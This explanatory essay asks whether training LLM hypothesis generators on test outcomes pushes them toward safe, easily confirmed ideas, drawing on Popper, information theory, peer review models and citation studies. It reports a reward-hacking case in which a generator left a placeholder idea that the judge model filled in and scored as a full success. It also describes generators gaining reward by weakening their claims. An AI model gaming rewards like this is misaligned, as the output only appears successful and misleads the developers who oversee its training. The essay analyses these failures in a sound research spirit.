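# Do rewards for successful results push hypothesis generators toward safe, easily confirmed ideas?

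## The worry, and how a generator is trained on results

A hypothesis generator is a system, usually a large language model, that proposes hypotheses or research ideas for others to test. Its developers can pick out the better proposals, or they can train the model further so that its proposals improve. Training needs a reward, a number that marks each proposal as better or worse. The reward can be based on someone's opinion of the idea or on the results of testing it. Test results seem like the sounder basis, and research groups have begun to train generators on them. The worry is that a generator trained this way will propose small, safe hypotheses, because bold ones fail more often and take longer to prove useful.

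Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), is one such system. It is a set of programs built on the company's Gemini model. A scientist types in a research goal, and the programs search the literature, write candidate hypotheses, criticise them and revise them. The programs then compare the hypotheses in a tournament of simulated debates and use the results to give each one an Elo rating, the scoring system used in competitive chess. Scientists tested some of the proposals in the laboratory. Several existing drugs that the system had suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, killed leukaemia cells in a dish at clinically relevant concentrations.

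A hypothesis from Co-Scientist can be evaluated in two quite different ways, by tournament and in cell culture. The tournament rating is an example of judged promise, a score that people or a model give a proposal before any test. An outcome-based reward is a training signal that developers compute from the test result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, draws nearly the same distinction between judged novelty and valid novelty, and treats Co-Scientist's laboratory work as a rare case of valid novelty.

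### Why developers want to train on outcomes

It is easy to get a judgment of an idea's promise, and developers used such judgments as a reward first. *LDC* (2024) trained three scoring models, for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. The training scores came from peer reviews where these contained usable scores, and from another language model, Llama 3, where they did not. Each scoring model rated ideas from 0 to 1, and these ratings served as the reward.

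*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a panel of language models that debates whether a generated idea matches the core method of a real, accepted paper on the same question. A match earns 1, anything else earns 0, and nobody runs an experiment. Training follows a score literally, so it can reinforce an output that contains no idea. During development, it produced a generator that left a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judging model, which had been given the real paper's abstract, filled the gap with an idea of its own that matched the abstract, and awarded the full reward. The team seems to have fixed this, since the final panel gave no false positives on 177 expert-labelled examples.

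A judge that no generator can fool may still be wrong about which ideas will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared expert scores for research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, some from human experts and some from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After reviewers had scored the ideas on paper, 43 researchers each carried out one assigned at random, 24 working from a machine idea and 19 from a human one. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

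| Mean score (1–10) | Machine ideas before | Machine ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Human ideas are ahead in the "after" columns, but this reversal is much weaker evidence because the difference is not significant when each idea counts once. Part of the explanation is that reviewers who read only a proposal tended to assume the method would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see whether it had. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed missing baselines and poor metrics that the proposals had not prompted reviewers to consider.

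The study has two limits. The ideas all concerned prompting, which is a narrow and quick kind of research. The "after" scores are also still reviewers' opinions, though of completed work, so the study compares uninformed with informed judgement more than it compares judgement with measured results. Still, Si and colleagues made the natural suggestion of using empirical outcomes as rewards for training generators.

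Language models are also unreliable judges. *HindSight* (2026) compares a model's novelty ratings with the papers that researchers later published. Ideas with higher ratings were less likely to match a real paper, with a correlation of −0.29. However, this measure is biased, because an idea that nobody took up scores zero however good it was, and that probably includes some of the boldest ideas.

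Judgments of a hypothesis's promise can also favor safe ideas over bold ones. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended more on how probable they thought it was (a coefficient of 0.31) than on how novel they found it (0.12). A generator trained on these ratings might well become cautious even if no one ran an experiment. Automated judges would not reproduce the scientists' preferences faithfully. Bao and colleagues prompted three with the scientists' own rating instructions, and none correlated with the scientists above 0.35 on any dimension.

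### One training step

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained a generator on outcomes in about the barest form possible. One of their tasks was to improve a recipe for training a small language model to solve mathematics problems. A single step goes like this:

1. The generator reads the existing code and writes 256 ideas for improving it.
2. A second system turns each idea into code and runs the experiment.
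3. Each idea receives a reward equal to the accuracy that the resulting mathematics model reaches on a fixed set of problems. An idea whose code fails to run receives 0.
4. An update to the generator's parameters makes ideas like the high-scoring ones likelier and ideas like the low-scoring ones less likely.

Then the cycle starts again with a fresh batch. The update shifts the generator's probabilities so that the kinds of ideas that did well come up more often next time, but it does not store the ideas themselves.

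The update needs some standard for what counts as a high score, and in group-relative training (GRPO, for group relative policy optimization) the batch itself supplies it. Each proposal gets an "advantage", which sets the direction and size of the push:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the batch) ÷ standard deviation of the batch's rewards

In a toy batch of four ideas, three reach 60%, 50% and 40% accuracy and one crashes and scores 0. The mean is 37.5 and the standard deviation about 22.8, so the advantages are roughly +0.99, +0.55, +0.11 and −1.65. The idea that reached 40% is worse than the unmodified recipe, which reaches 48%, but the update still makes ideas like it slightly more likely because the crash lowered the mean. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much a rare, very large success counts.

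Testing the proposals is the expensive part of training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost for a modest case, in which each test means training a model with 486 million parameters. One run takes about 45 hours on a current high-end AI processor. A schedule of 100 updates, with 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals for each, requires 25,600 runs, or about 1.15 million processor-hours, and would cost over $16 million.

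They therefore trained their generator on predicted results. A language model read records of real experiments and estimated how much each new proposal would gain. From time to time, the team ran the proposals with the highest estimates and added the actual results to the records. This method falls between the two kinds of reward. Each proposal is scored before it is tested, as with judged promise, but real outcomes keep correcting the scores. The correction seems essential, because with a fixed set of records, the predictions eventually ranked proposals worse than chance.

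Another difficulty, besides money, is that a test measures an idea together with the skill of whoever carries it out, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out. In the 2026 experiments by Si and colleagues, before any training, ideas that Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed for the mathematics task ran successfully 84% of the time when the same model wrote the code, and 42% of the time when GPT-5 wrote it. When a good idea is carried out badly, the generator receives the same training signal as it would for a bad idea.

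### The argument for drift

A running example helps to keep the argument honest. Suppose a generator can propose two kinds of hypothesis:

- A safe hypothesis succeeds 80% of the time and is then worth 1, which makes 0.8 on average.
- A bold hypothesis succeeds 5% of the time and is then worth 40, which makes 2 on average.

A hundred safe proposals produce about 80 successes with a total value of 80, while a hundred bold ones produce about 5 successes with a total value of 200. These numbers are invented to give bold proposals the higher average value. Results from bold proposals also vary far more, since a batch of twenty has a 36% chance of containing no successes.

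With these numbers, frequent failure is not enough to make the worry follow. A reward that captured the full value of every hypothesis would be higher, on average, for the bold kind. To get from there to a generator that plays safe takes an argument with four premises:

1. Bold hypotheses pay off rarely, strongly and late.
2. The reward registers less of a bold hypothesis's value than of a safe hypothesis's value.
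3. Training moves the generator toward whatever earns the most registered reward.
4. The resulting mix of hypotheses is worse for inquiry.

Premises 1 to 3 are meant to predict drift, which here means a rise during training in the share of a generator's hypotheses that are safe. Premise 4, if true, would make drift a problem.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that human scientists rarely attempt risky problems with long waits for confirmation, because their incentives favour conservative projects and steady output. It is less clear whether AI scientists systematically favour certain types of idea, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for more research on this. Si and colleagues note that in research, one breakthrough is worth more than many safe ideas with a high average. In their training runs, the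 average reward rose but the highest reward did not.

Each premise can fail on its own. How rarely and how late bold hypotheses pay off is a factual question about science, and the answer may vary a great deal between fields. A bold idea in drug development can take years to prove itself. In another of the tasks that Si and colleagues set, pre-training a small language model, every experiment had a fixed budget of 25 minutes. Delay hardly comes into it there, at least if the 25-minute result is what one cares about. (Whether the same idea would help a much larger model is a slower question, and their reward did not include it.)

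A reward can miss some of a hypothesis's value in several ways. The most obvious is that the value arrives after the reward window, the time after a test within which results still count toward the reward. A reward that records only success or failure also misses value, because it treats a result worth 40 like a result worth 1. But premise 2 as it stands is too weak to support the argument. Showing that the reward misses some value doesn't show that training will favour safe hypotheses, because that depends on how much it misses. In the running example, if the reward counts the full value of safe hypotheses, it has to miss more than 60% of the value of bold ones before the safe ones earn more on average. If half of the bold hypotheses' value arrives too late, they still earn 1 on average, against 0.8 for safe ones. If three quarters arrives too late, they earn 0.5 and fall behind.

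Training works from finite batches, which premise 3 does not take into account. The bold kind's average of 2 shows up only over many trials, and a batch without a bold success contains no trace of it. A generator could therefore drift toward safe hypotheses even under a reward that registered everything, because the rare successes did not turn up early enough. Premise 3 would then be false, and the drift would happen by a route that the argument does not describe. One lucky success early on could also pull the generator toward a bold line that is not worth pursuing.

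Drift toward safe hypotheses might do no harm. A laboratory with plenty of bold ideas of its own, but too few careful small ones, may benefit from a cautious generator. In the example, replacing a bold hypothesis with a safe one lowers expected value by 1.2, but that figure assumes that the values of different hypotheses simply add up and that nobody else is already working on the bold ones.

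## Incremental, easily confirmed and uninformative are different properties

People who worry about drift tend to describe the hypotheses they fear in several ways at once, as small, obvious, predictable and all alike. These descriptions refer to four properties that can occur separately:

- A hypothesis is incremental when it stays close to existing work.
- It is easily confirmed when it has a high probability of success before anyone tests it.
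- It is uninformative when testing it would barely change what people believe, whatever the result.
- A set of hypotheses lacks diversity when its members are much the same.

A reward may push a generator toward one of these properties and not the others. The safe hypothesis in the running example is easily confirmed, since it succeeds 80% of the time, but it need not be incremental. For example, a biologist who discovers a new species of newt might propose that it has a heart. Nobody has examined the species before, so the hypothesis doesn't extend earlier work on it, but everyone would already expect it to be true.

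### Cases that separate the four

Repeating a published experiment is about as incremental as research gets. But if many researchers doubt the original result, the replication has a real chance of failing, so it is not easily confirmed. It is also informative, because either outcome would change how confident some researchers are in the original result.

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin through incremental, low-risk work. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, gives it as a classic example of routine research with an enormous payoff. According to the article *Alexander Fleming*, he was studying the bacterium *Staphylococcus* in 1928 for a textbook chapter. He had left several culture plates on his workbench for about a month to see how prolonged exposure to room temperature affected the colonies. A mould got into one plate, and when Fleming came back from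 his holiday he noticed that no bacteria were growing around the mould.

The discovery was only partly luck. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) denied that it was really accidental, since Fleming had been looking for an effect of that kind. Fleming had seen a similar clear zone before, in his work on lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacteria.

A reward based on the question Fleming's plates were meant to settle would have counted a minor result about room temperature and missed the antibiotic. Even a reward window of several years would have missed most of the value, because Fleming published in 1929 and, as *The Discovery of Penicillin* recounts, nobody made progress in isolating a usable drug for the next decade. Premise 2 of the argument for drift is that rewards undercount bold hypotheses, but here the reward would have missed nearly all the value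 of a routine piece of work. One famous case can't show how often this happens, and O'Connor adds that conservative science more often brings small, dependable progress.

O'Connor's paper also illustrates how easy it is to confuse being incremental with being easily confirmed. She first describes conservative science as work that takes small steps along established paths, which makes it incremental. Her mathematical model defines it as work that earns steady, dependable credit, which is closer to being easily confirmed. She presents this as a simplification that fits some cases better than others. Studies that infer a paper's novelty from its citations need similar care in interpretation, since they mostly measure the paper's distance from existing work and not how probable its claims were.

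Diversity is a property of a set of hypotheses, so it can vary independently of how informative each one is. A generator could propose a hundred hypotheses from a hundred different fields, each of which any specialist in the field would already expect to be true. The set would be very diverse, but testing it would teach us almost nothing.

A generator could also propose one bold idea repeatedly in different words. Twenty independent bold hypotheses from the running example have a 64% chance of including at least one success. Twenty versions of the same idea have only a 5% chance, because they succeed or fail together. A reward that scores each proposal on its own gives both sets the same average, 2 per proposal, even though the twenty versions together are worth little more than one of them. Diversity collapse, the concentration of a generator's proposals on a few kinds of idea, could therefore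 happen without any drift toward safe hypotheses.

### Claims that say more are less probable

Being incremental is no great fault in a hypothesis, as the replication shows. Being easily confirmed is more of a problem, for a reason that Popper put in very general terms. He used a weather forecast as his example. Let *a* be the statement that it will rain on Friday and *b* the statement that it will be fine on Saturday. The combined forecast, *ab*, tells us more than either part does. It is also less likely to be true, because it fails if either part fails. If each part has a 50% chance and the two are independent, the combined forecast has a 25% chance. Writing Ct for the content of a statement and p for its probability, Popper stated the two relations side by side:

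Ct(a) ≤ Ct(ab) ≥ Ct(b)

p(a) ≥ p(ab) ≤ p(b)

Adding to a claim never reduces its content or raises its probability. Popper concluded that anyone who wants knowledge to grow cannot also aim for highly probable theories. "Science does not aim, primarily, at high probabilities," he wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). It aims at highly informative theories that are supported by experience, and a hypothesis can be very probable just because it contains almost no information.

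If a hypothesis generator receives a training reward of 1 when a test confirms its hypothesis and 0 when it does not, its average reward is the probability of confirmation. The generator can raise that probability by weakening its claim, without having a better idea. For example, it could change "This compound slows tumour growth in mice and in patients" to "This compound slows tumour growth in mice", and then to "This compound affects tumour growth in mice". Each weaker version is less informative but at least as probable as the one before it.

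Some outcome-based rewards don't have this problem. In the 2026 experiments by Si and colleagues, each proposal was a change to some code and included no claim that the generator could weaken.

The least informative claims fit any result. Popper thought that the followers of Marx, Freud and Adler saw confirmations everywhere because they could count whatever happened as one. A generator that produced such hypotheses would earn the success reward every time, unless someone checked in advance that the test could disconfirm them.

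Even where a test can go against a claim, "confirmed" can mean that the evidence raised the claim's probability or that the claim is now probable, and these two meanings can favour opposite hypotheses. Popper showed this with a die. Suppose we learn only that a throw came up even. The probability that it is a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability that it isn't falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports "six", but "not a six" is still twice as probable. A developer who rewarded the claim with the higher final probability would reward the cautious claim even though the evidence went against it. Rewarding the rise in probability would favour the riskier claim.

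Popper wanted theories that were improbable because they ruled out a lot, and that then survived severe tests. He did not value improbability for its own sake. The 5% in the running example is a success rate, which can be low because the hypotheses are confused or because there is no good reason to believe them. Popper's argument gives no reason to value such hypotheses. As O'Connor remarks, nobody is interested in research that will probably fail and has no chance of making significant progress.

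### How much a test can be expected to teach

Popper's argument concerns what we would learn from a claim if it were true. To estimate how informative a test will be, we also have to consider the possibility that the claim is false.

Popper originally measured a statement's content as 1 − p, where p is the statement's probability. He later discussed a suggestion by John Kemeny and C. L. Hamblin to use −log₂ p instead, which gives the content in bits. A statement with a 50% probability then has 1 bit of content, and each halving of the probability adds another bit.

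The same formula can measure how surprising a test result is. Suppose a test is decisive, meaning that it shows for certain whether the hypothesis is true. If people gave the hypothesis a probability p beforehand, a success teaches them −log₂ p bits and a failure teaches them −log₂(1 − p) bits. Nobody knows in advance which it will be, so the expected information is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

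expected information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Prior probability | Bits if it succeeds | Bits if it fails | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 80% (safe hypothesis) | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% (bold hypothesis) | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

On average, a decisive test of a hypothesis with a 95% prior probability is as informative as a decisive test of one with a 5% prior, because a decisive test of a claim is also a decisive test of its denial. We would learn a lot, and equally much, if the first hypothesis failed or the second succeeded, but each of those outcomes has only a 5% chance.

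Expected information therefore penalises triviality and long shots equally. It would rightly steer a generator away from trivial hypotheses like the one about the newt's heart, but it would also rank the safe hypothesis in the running example (0.72 bits) well above the bold one (0.29 bits). A developer who adopted it to get bolder hypotheses could end up with safer ones, at least compared with a reward that reflected the full value of each success.

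Popper would not have accepted this ranking. He preferred a bold conjecture to a string of truisms, even if the conjecture soon turned out to be false, because he thought we learn a lot from its failure. But in the table, the bold hypothesis's failure yields only 0.07 bits of information, since almost everyone expected it.

Some of this disagreement is about how much the test reveals. Suppose the bold hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true and eight equally likely rivals share the other 95%. A test that shows only whether the bold hypothesis is true yields 0.29 bits on average. A test that shows which of the nine is true yields 3.14 bits, mostly from cases in which the bold hypothesis is wrong. The test's reliability matters too. If a hypothesis has a 50% prior, a perfectly accurate test yields 1 bit, but one that is right only 60% of the time yields an expected 0.03 bits. Judging how informative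 a proposal is therefore requires knowing how it will be tested.

Bits also leave out what the knowledge is worth, which is why the measure disagrees with the running example. A true bold hypothesis is worth 40 and a true safe one is worth 1, but the formula contains only their probabilities. Suppose people can act on a hypothesis or ignore it, and acting on a false one loses 10. Then they should not act on either kind without testing it, because they would lose an average of 1.2 on the safe one and 7.5 on the bold one. A decisive test lets them act only when the hypothesis is true, so the test is worth 0.8 for the safe hypothesis and 2 for the bold one, the same averages as in the running example. By this measure, the bold hypothesis is the better one to test.

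### Whose beliefs have to change

All these calculations used one probability for everyone, but in practice scientists disagree, and a result that surprises one may not surprise another. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) presents a model based on this disagreement. Ex ante review happens before the research, as when a panel reads a grant proposal, and ex post review happens afterwards, as when a journal's referees read the finished paper.

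The model assumes that scientists value a result for the change it makes in what people believe. The change can go in either direction, so growing confidence in a leading theory counts, and so does a successful replication. The value of an experiment is then an average over its possible outcomes:

value of experiment = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the change in belief it causes)

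If a person uses her own probabilities, cares only about her own beliefs and measures changes in them in bits, a decisive experiment is worth exactly the expected information in the table above. But the probabilities and the beliefs can belong to different people. For example, an author who wants to publish uses her own probabilities to predict the experiment's result while hoping to change her colleagues' beliefs.

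Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with an imaginary experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Before the experiment, 70% of scientists in the field are practically certain that there is no life, and the other 30% are practically certain that there is. Each scientist values the result at 1 if it shows they were wrong and at 0 if it shows they were right.

| What the investigator wants | Value of the experiment |
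|---|---|
| To satisfy her own curiosity | 0 |
| To publish, if she is sure there is no life | 0.3 |
| To publish, if she is sure there is life | 0.7 |
| A grant, from reviewers who care about their own learning | 0 |
| A grant, from reviewers who care about the whole field's learning | 0.42 |

A researcher who is already sure whether there is life on Mars has no reason to test for it out of curiosity, because she expects to learn nothing from the experiment. But if she wants to publish, she expects the result to change the minds of those who disagree with her, who make up 30% if she is sure that Mars is lifeless and 70% if she is sure that there is life.

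Grant reviewers who consider only their own beliefs all expect to learn nothing, so they value the proposal at 0. If they consider the whole field's beliefs instead, the 70% who expect no life value it at 0.3 and the 30% who expect life value it at 0.7, for an average of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The average publishing value across all the scientists in the field is also 0.42, by the same arithmetic. But when scientists choose their own experiments, one who believes in Martian life can decide that the experiment is worth 0.7 to her and run it. If she has to ask a panel first, the decision depends on the panel's average, which is 0.42 whoever applies, and not on her own belief.

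The effect is larger when one investigator disagrees with everyone else. Suppose she gives a hypothesis a 90% chance and the rest of the field gives it 10%. She expects a decisive test to teach her colleagues about 3 bits, because she thinks the result will probably surprise them. They expect to learn 0.47 bits, because they think she is probably wrong. If she is right, they will agree that the experiment taught them a lot, but they have no reason to expect that beforehand. Review of finished work therefore favours hypotheses that the investigator thinks are probably true and her colleagues think are probably false.

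In the same situation, a reviewer of proposals uses his own probabilities twice, to predict the outcome and to estimate what people will learn from it. The proposals he rates highest test hypotheses that he and his colleagues each consider 50% likely to be true. This is a limited kind of caution, because it counts against long shots and equally against hypotheses that everyone expects to succeed.

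Disagreeing with the field helps an author only up to a point, because real experiments are noisy and a field that is almost completely sure of something will dismiss a contrary result as a fluke. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the ideal question for an author is one on which she is completely convinced and her colleagues are largely, but not wholly, convinced of the opposite. Authors in the model avoid questions that the field considers settled, even when they strongly disagree with the field's answer. Those questions would include some of the boldest hypotheses.

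Lone dissenters are also rare, so Gross and Bergstrom ran a simulation in which investigators usually share the majority's view. Each of 50 investigators looked at 15 random questions and chose the most promising one. Those who wanted to publish mostly chose questions on which the field disagreed and was, on average, somewhat sceptical of the investigator's own position. Those who wanted a grant from reviewers who cared about what they themselves would learn chose questions on which nearly everyone thought either answer about equally likely. When reviewers cared about what the field would learn, investigators proposed experiments that would settle a controversy, provided the two camps weren't too entrenched.

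Gross and Bergstrom think this explains why funders so often complain about timid proposals. They cite a survey of scientists who had received rapid COVID-19 funding from the Fast Grants programme. 44% of respondents said that with steady, unconstrained funding they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely. The answers fit the model, but they would also fit many other explanations of timid proposals, and scientists who say they would take risks might not take them.

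Rewarding hypothesis generators for judged promise corresponds to reviewing proposals, and rewarding them for outcomes corresponds to reviewing finished work. In the model, judgement before the test discourages long shots, while judgement after it makes some of them attractive. This goes against the simple claim that rewarding outcomes leads to caution. It is at least compatible with Bao and colleagues' finding that scientists rating untested hypotheses cared more about probability than about novelty.

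How far the comparison holds for training depends on what the generator knows. In the model, an investigator chooses an experiment according to what she expects to happen, and the model does not include later experiments that would show whether she was right. In training, rewards depend on actual results. Suppose a developer rewards each tested hypothesis by the bits of surprise its result causes in the field, and the field gives bold hypotheses a 5% chance of success. If the field is right, bold hypotheses earn 0.29 bits on average, compared with 0.72 for safe ones. They earn more than safe ones only if they succeed more than about 15% of the time, and they earn 2.2 bits if they succeed half the time. Such a reward would favour bold hypotheses that the field underrates, but a generator with no better information than the field would gain nothing by being bold.

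The other condition is that the reward must depend on how much a result changes belief, and a reward for success does not. When a hypothesis that the field gave a 95% chance of being true fails a decisive test, the field learns 4.32 bits, as much as it would from the success of a hypothesis it gave a 5% chance. A success-or-failure reward gives that failure 0. Gross and Bergstrom's argument would therefore apply to a generator if its developers explicitly rewarded surprise, as some exploration bonuses do, but not if they rewarded it only for being right.

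## What citation studies show about novel research

Premise 1 of the argument for drift is that bold hypotheses rarely succeed, but that their successes are large and come late. Citation studies can test parts of this because they follow very large numbers of papers for years. They measure a paper's success by how often later papers cite it, and its novelty by unusual features of its references or subject matter. Both measures are stand-ins, and novelty is harder to measure than success.

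### Reading novelty off a reference list

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, treated research as a matter of combining existing pieces of knowledge, with each cited journal standing for one piece. They scored a paper in three steps:

1. List every pair of journals in the paper's references, and keep the pairs that no paper since 1980 had cited together.
2. For each new pair, work out how far the two journals keep the same company, meaning how similar the sets of journals are that other papers cite alongside each of them. The result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).
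3. Subtract each of these similarities from 1 and add up the results, so that a pair from distant fields counts for more.

One of their examples is a 2001 paper on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Nobody knew how the drug worked. Peter Klein and his colleagues connected it with research on an enzyme that helps keep genes switched off, and showed that the drug blocks this enzyme. The paper cites 42 journals, which form 861 pairs, nine of them new. One new pair was *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, which had a similarity of 0.12 and so added 0.88 to the paper's novelty score. The total was 6.89, which put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty. It also became one of the most cited papers in its field and led to many studies of valproic acid as a cancer drug.

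Wang and colleagues scored 661,643 articles from 2001, across all the sciences. (Their tables have about 1.04 million entries because a paper in several subject categories counts once in each.) About 89% had no new pair, and more than half of the other 11% had exactly one. They called a paper "highly novel" if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and "moderately novel" if it had at least one new pair but a lower score. The median highly novel paper had seven new pairs.

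### More hits and more flops

Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be cited very often and also more likely to be cited very little. Wang and colleagues counted citations over 15 years and adjusted for field, number of authors, international collaboration and length of the reference list. Compared with papers that had no new pair, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field. They also had 15% higher odds of being in the bottom tenth rather than the middle 80%. Moderately novel papers had 13% higher odds of being in the top 1% and no higher odds of being in the bottom tenth.

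An earlier version of the study, which followed citations for 14 years, found a 40% advantage for highly novel papers instead of 57%. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) summarised that version under the same title.

Before any adjustment, 3.1% of highly novel papers reached the top 1%, compared with 0.9% of papers with no new pair. This doesn't quite match premise 1, because in the running example the bold hypothesis usually fails and the safe one usually works, and citation counts for published papers have no clear equivalent of "works".

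The difference in spread is also much milder than in the running example. The statistical model that Wang and colleagues used describes the variance of citations like this:

variance = mean + dispersion × mean²

Highly novel papers had 18% higher dispersion, so their standard deviation was at most about 8% larger relative to the mean. In the running example, the standard deviation is half the mean for safe hypotheses and more than four times the mean for bold ones.

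Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, found a similar pattern without using reference lists. They built a network of chemicals from nearly 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, and linked two chemicals whenever the same abstract was about both. The network falls into clusters of closely related chemicals, roughly corresponding to subfields. Each link in a new paper is then one of five moves:

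- A jump involves a chemical that was not yet in the network.
- A new consolidation is the first link between two known chemicals in the same cluster.
- A new bridge is the first link between known chemicals in different clusters.
- A repeat consolidation or a repeat bridge goes over a link that someone has already published.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links. Most of these possible links are presumably worthless, but Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were passing up opportunities.

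Papers with rarer moves received more citations on average, about 2.26 more for each tenfold drop in the probability of the move, and their citation counts also varied more. Foster and colleagues measured rarity by −log p, the formula the previous section used for the content of a statement. Here, though, p is the probability that a scientist chooses that kind of move, which could be low even for a claim that is very likely to be true.

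The most cited papers contained more jumps and new consolidations than papers in general. The same was true of papers that winners of 137 biology, medicine and chemistry prizes wrote in the 30 years before their awards. The differences were small in absolute terms but substantial relative to the low base rates. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers take more risks, have more foresight or are just luckier. This is hard to settle with a sample of winners, because it excludes people who took the same risks without success.

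Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) suggest in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* that the best work is usually not bold all the way through. They analysed 17.9 million papers and compared how often each pair of journals was cited together with how often this would happen by chance. They then checked whether each paper's typical pair was more conventional than that of most papers, and whether its most unusual pairs were rarer than chance would predict. They defined a "hit" as a paper in the top 5% for citations after eight years, so the average hit rate is 5 in 100.

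| Hits per 100 papers | With some unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional overall | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers were mostly familiar work with something unexpected added. Papers with unusual pairs and a less conventional core did hardly better than average. If research proposals behave like papers, many of the best ones would fit neither kind in the running example. A generator could produce them by adding one risky element to an otherwise well-understood project.

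The wider spread in citations is the best-supported part of premise 1, because it appears under different measures of novelty and in different kinds of material. Wang and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Lee Fleming, which found that patents with unfamiliar combinations of technologies had more variable citations. In Wang and colleagues' own data, the wider spread did not hold up in the social sciences or the humanities, though they suspect this is because their database covers those fields poorly.

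Whether novel work does better on average is less settled. In the data of Wang and colleagues, highly novel papers received about 16% more citations than comparable papers. *The Right Job and the Job Right* (2019), which measures novelty by unusual combinations of keywords in more than ten million papers, reports a gain of over 40% for high novelty. But in Fleming's data, unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations on average. In a 2012 study, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues also found fewer citations for papers with unusual pairs of medical subject headings. The disagreement matters for the argument, since bold hypotheses in the running example are worth protecting only because their average value is higher.

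### Late recognition, by some measures

Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with every citation window from one to 15 years. The table gives the odds of being in the top 1%, compared with papers that had no new pair.

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| 3 | no clear difference | 10% lower |
| 5 | 17% higher | no clear difference |
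| 9 | 40% higher | 7% higher |
| 15 | 57% higher | 13% higher |

Highly novel papers had a clear advantage from the fourth year, while moderately novel ones took nine years to gain one. A two-year reward window would therefore have put the highly novel papers at a disadvantage, but a five-year window would not have. It is a little surprising that the moderately novel papers took longer, and it means that bolder work does not always take longer to win recognition.

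Part of the delay arises because the citation advantage of highly novel papers comes from other fields, whose citations arrive slowly for every kind of paper. Highly novel papers were no more likely than others to be top cited in their own fields, even after 15 years, but their odds of being top cited in other fields were 95% higher. On average, citations from other fields outnumber those from the home field only after about seven years. Wang and colleagues suspect that established researchers in the home field also resist new approaches. Their results are consistent with that, but also with the possibility that a paper drawing on two fields is more useful to the second one.

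Journals may contribute as well. Highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor was about 17% lower than that of comparable papers. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a year.) Editors who want a high impact factor have a reason to avoid papers that attract few early citations, though authors may also not submit such papers to leading journals. Highly novel papers had an early disadvantage over other papers only in the top tenth of journals. Both there and in the remaining journals, they did better relative to other papers when citations were counted over a longer period, so the choice of journal can't explain the whole delay.

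More seriously, the early penalty depends on how novelty is measured. Wang and colleagues also ran their analysis with a score adapted from Uzzi and colleagues, which counts rare pairs of journals as novel, not only first-ever pairs. Papers with higher scores were more likely to be top cited in the short run. But when the team compared only the most atypical 1% of papers with the rest, the early penalty returned. The result for impact factors also changed direction, depending on which other variables the analysis included.

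Wang and colleagues saw this inconsistency as a reason to prefer their own measure, which gave the same results throughout. They also mention a 2014 objection by Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans, who argued that disciplinary differences and citations of star journals such as *Nature* and *Science* distort the older measure. Uzzi and colleagues had found their pattern field by field, which partly addresses the objection about disciplines but not the one about star journals. Still, the penalty appears reliably for first-ever pairings but only sometimes for rare ones, so it may have more to do with first-ever pairings than with novelty in general.

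Evidence from the chemical network supports the same conclusion. Foster and colleagues counted citations for only three years, but papers with new links or jumps already averaged more than conservative ones. Novel research is therefore not always slow to win attention. This is compatible with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who covered every field and measured a paper's chance of being in the top 1% by citations. The growing long-run advantage of novel papers is fairly secure, at least in the natural sciences and engineering, but the early penalty is much less certain.

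### The failures that nobody published

These figures cover only published papers. They leave out projects that produced nothing publishable, which are probably more common in risky research. If so, the true spread of outcomes is wider than the spread of citations, and the true average for risky work is lower, but the size of these differences can't be measured from citation data.

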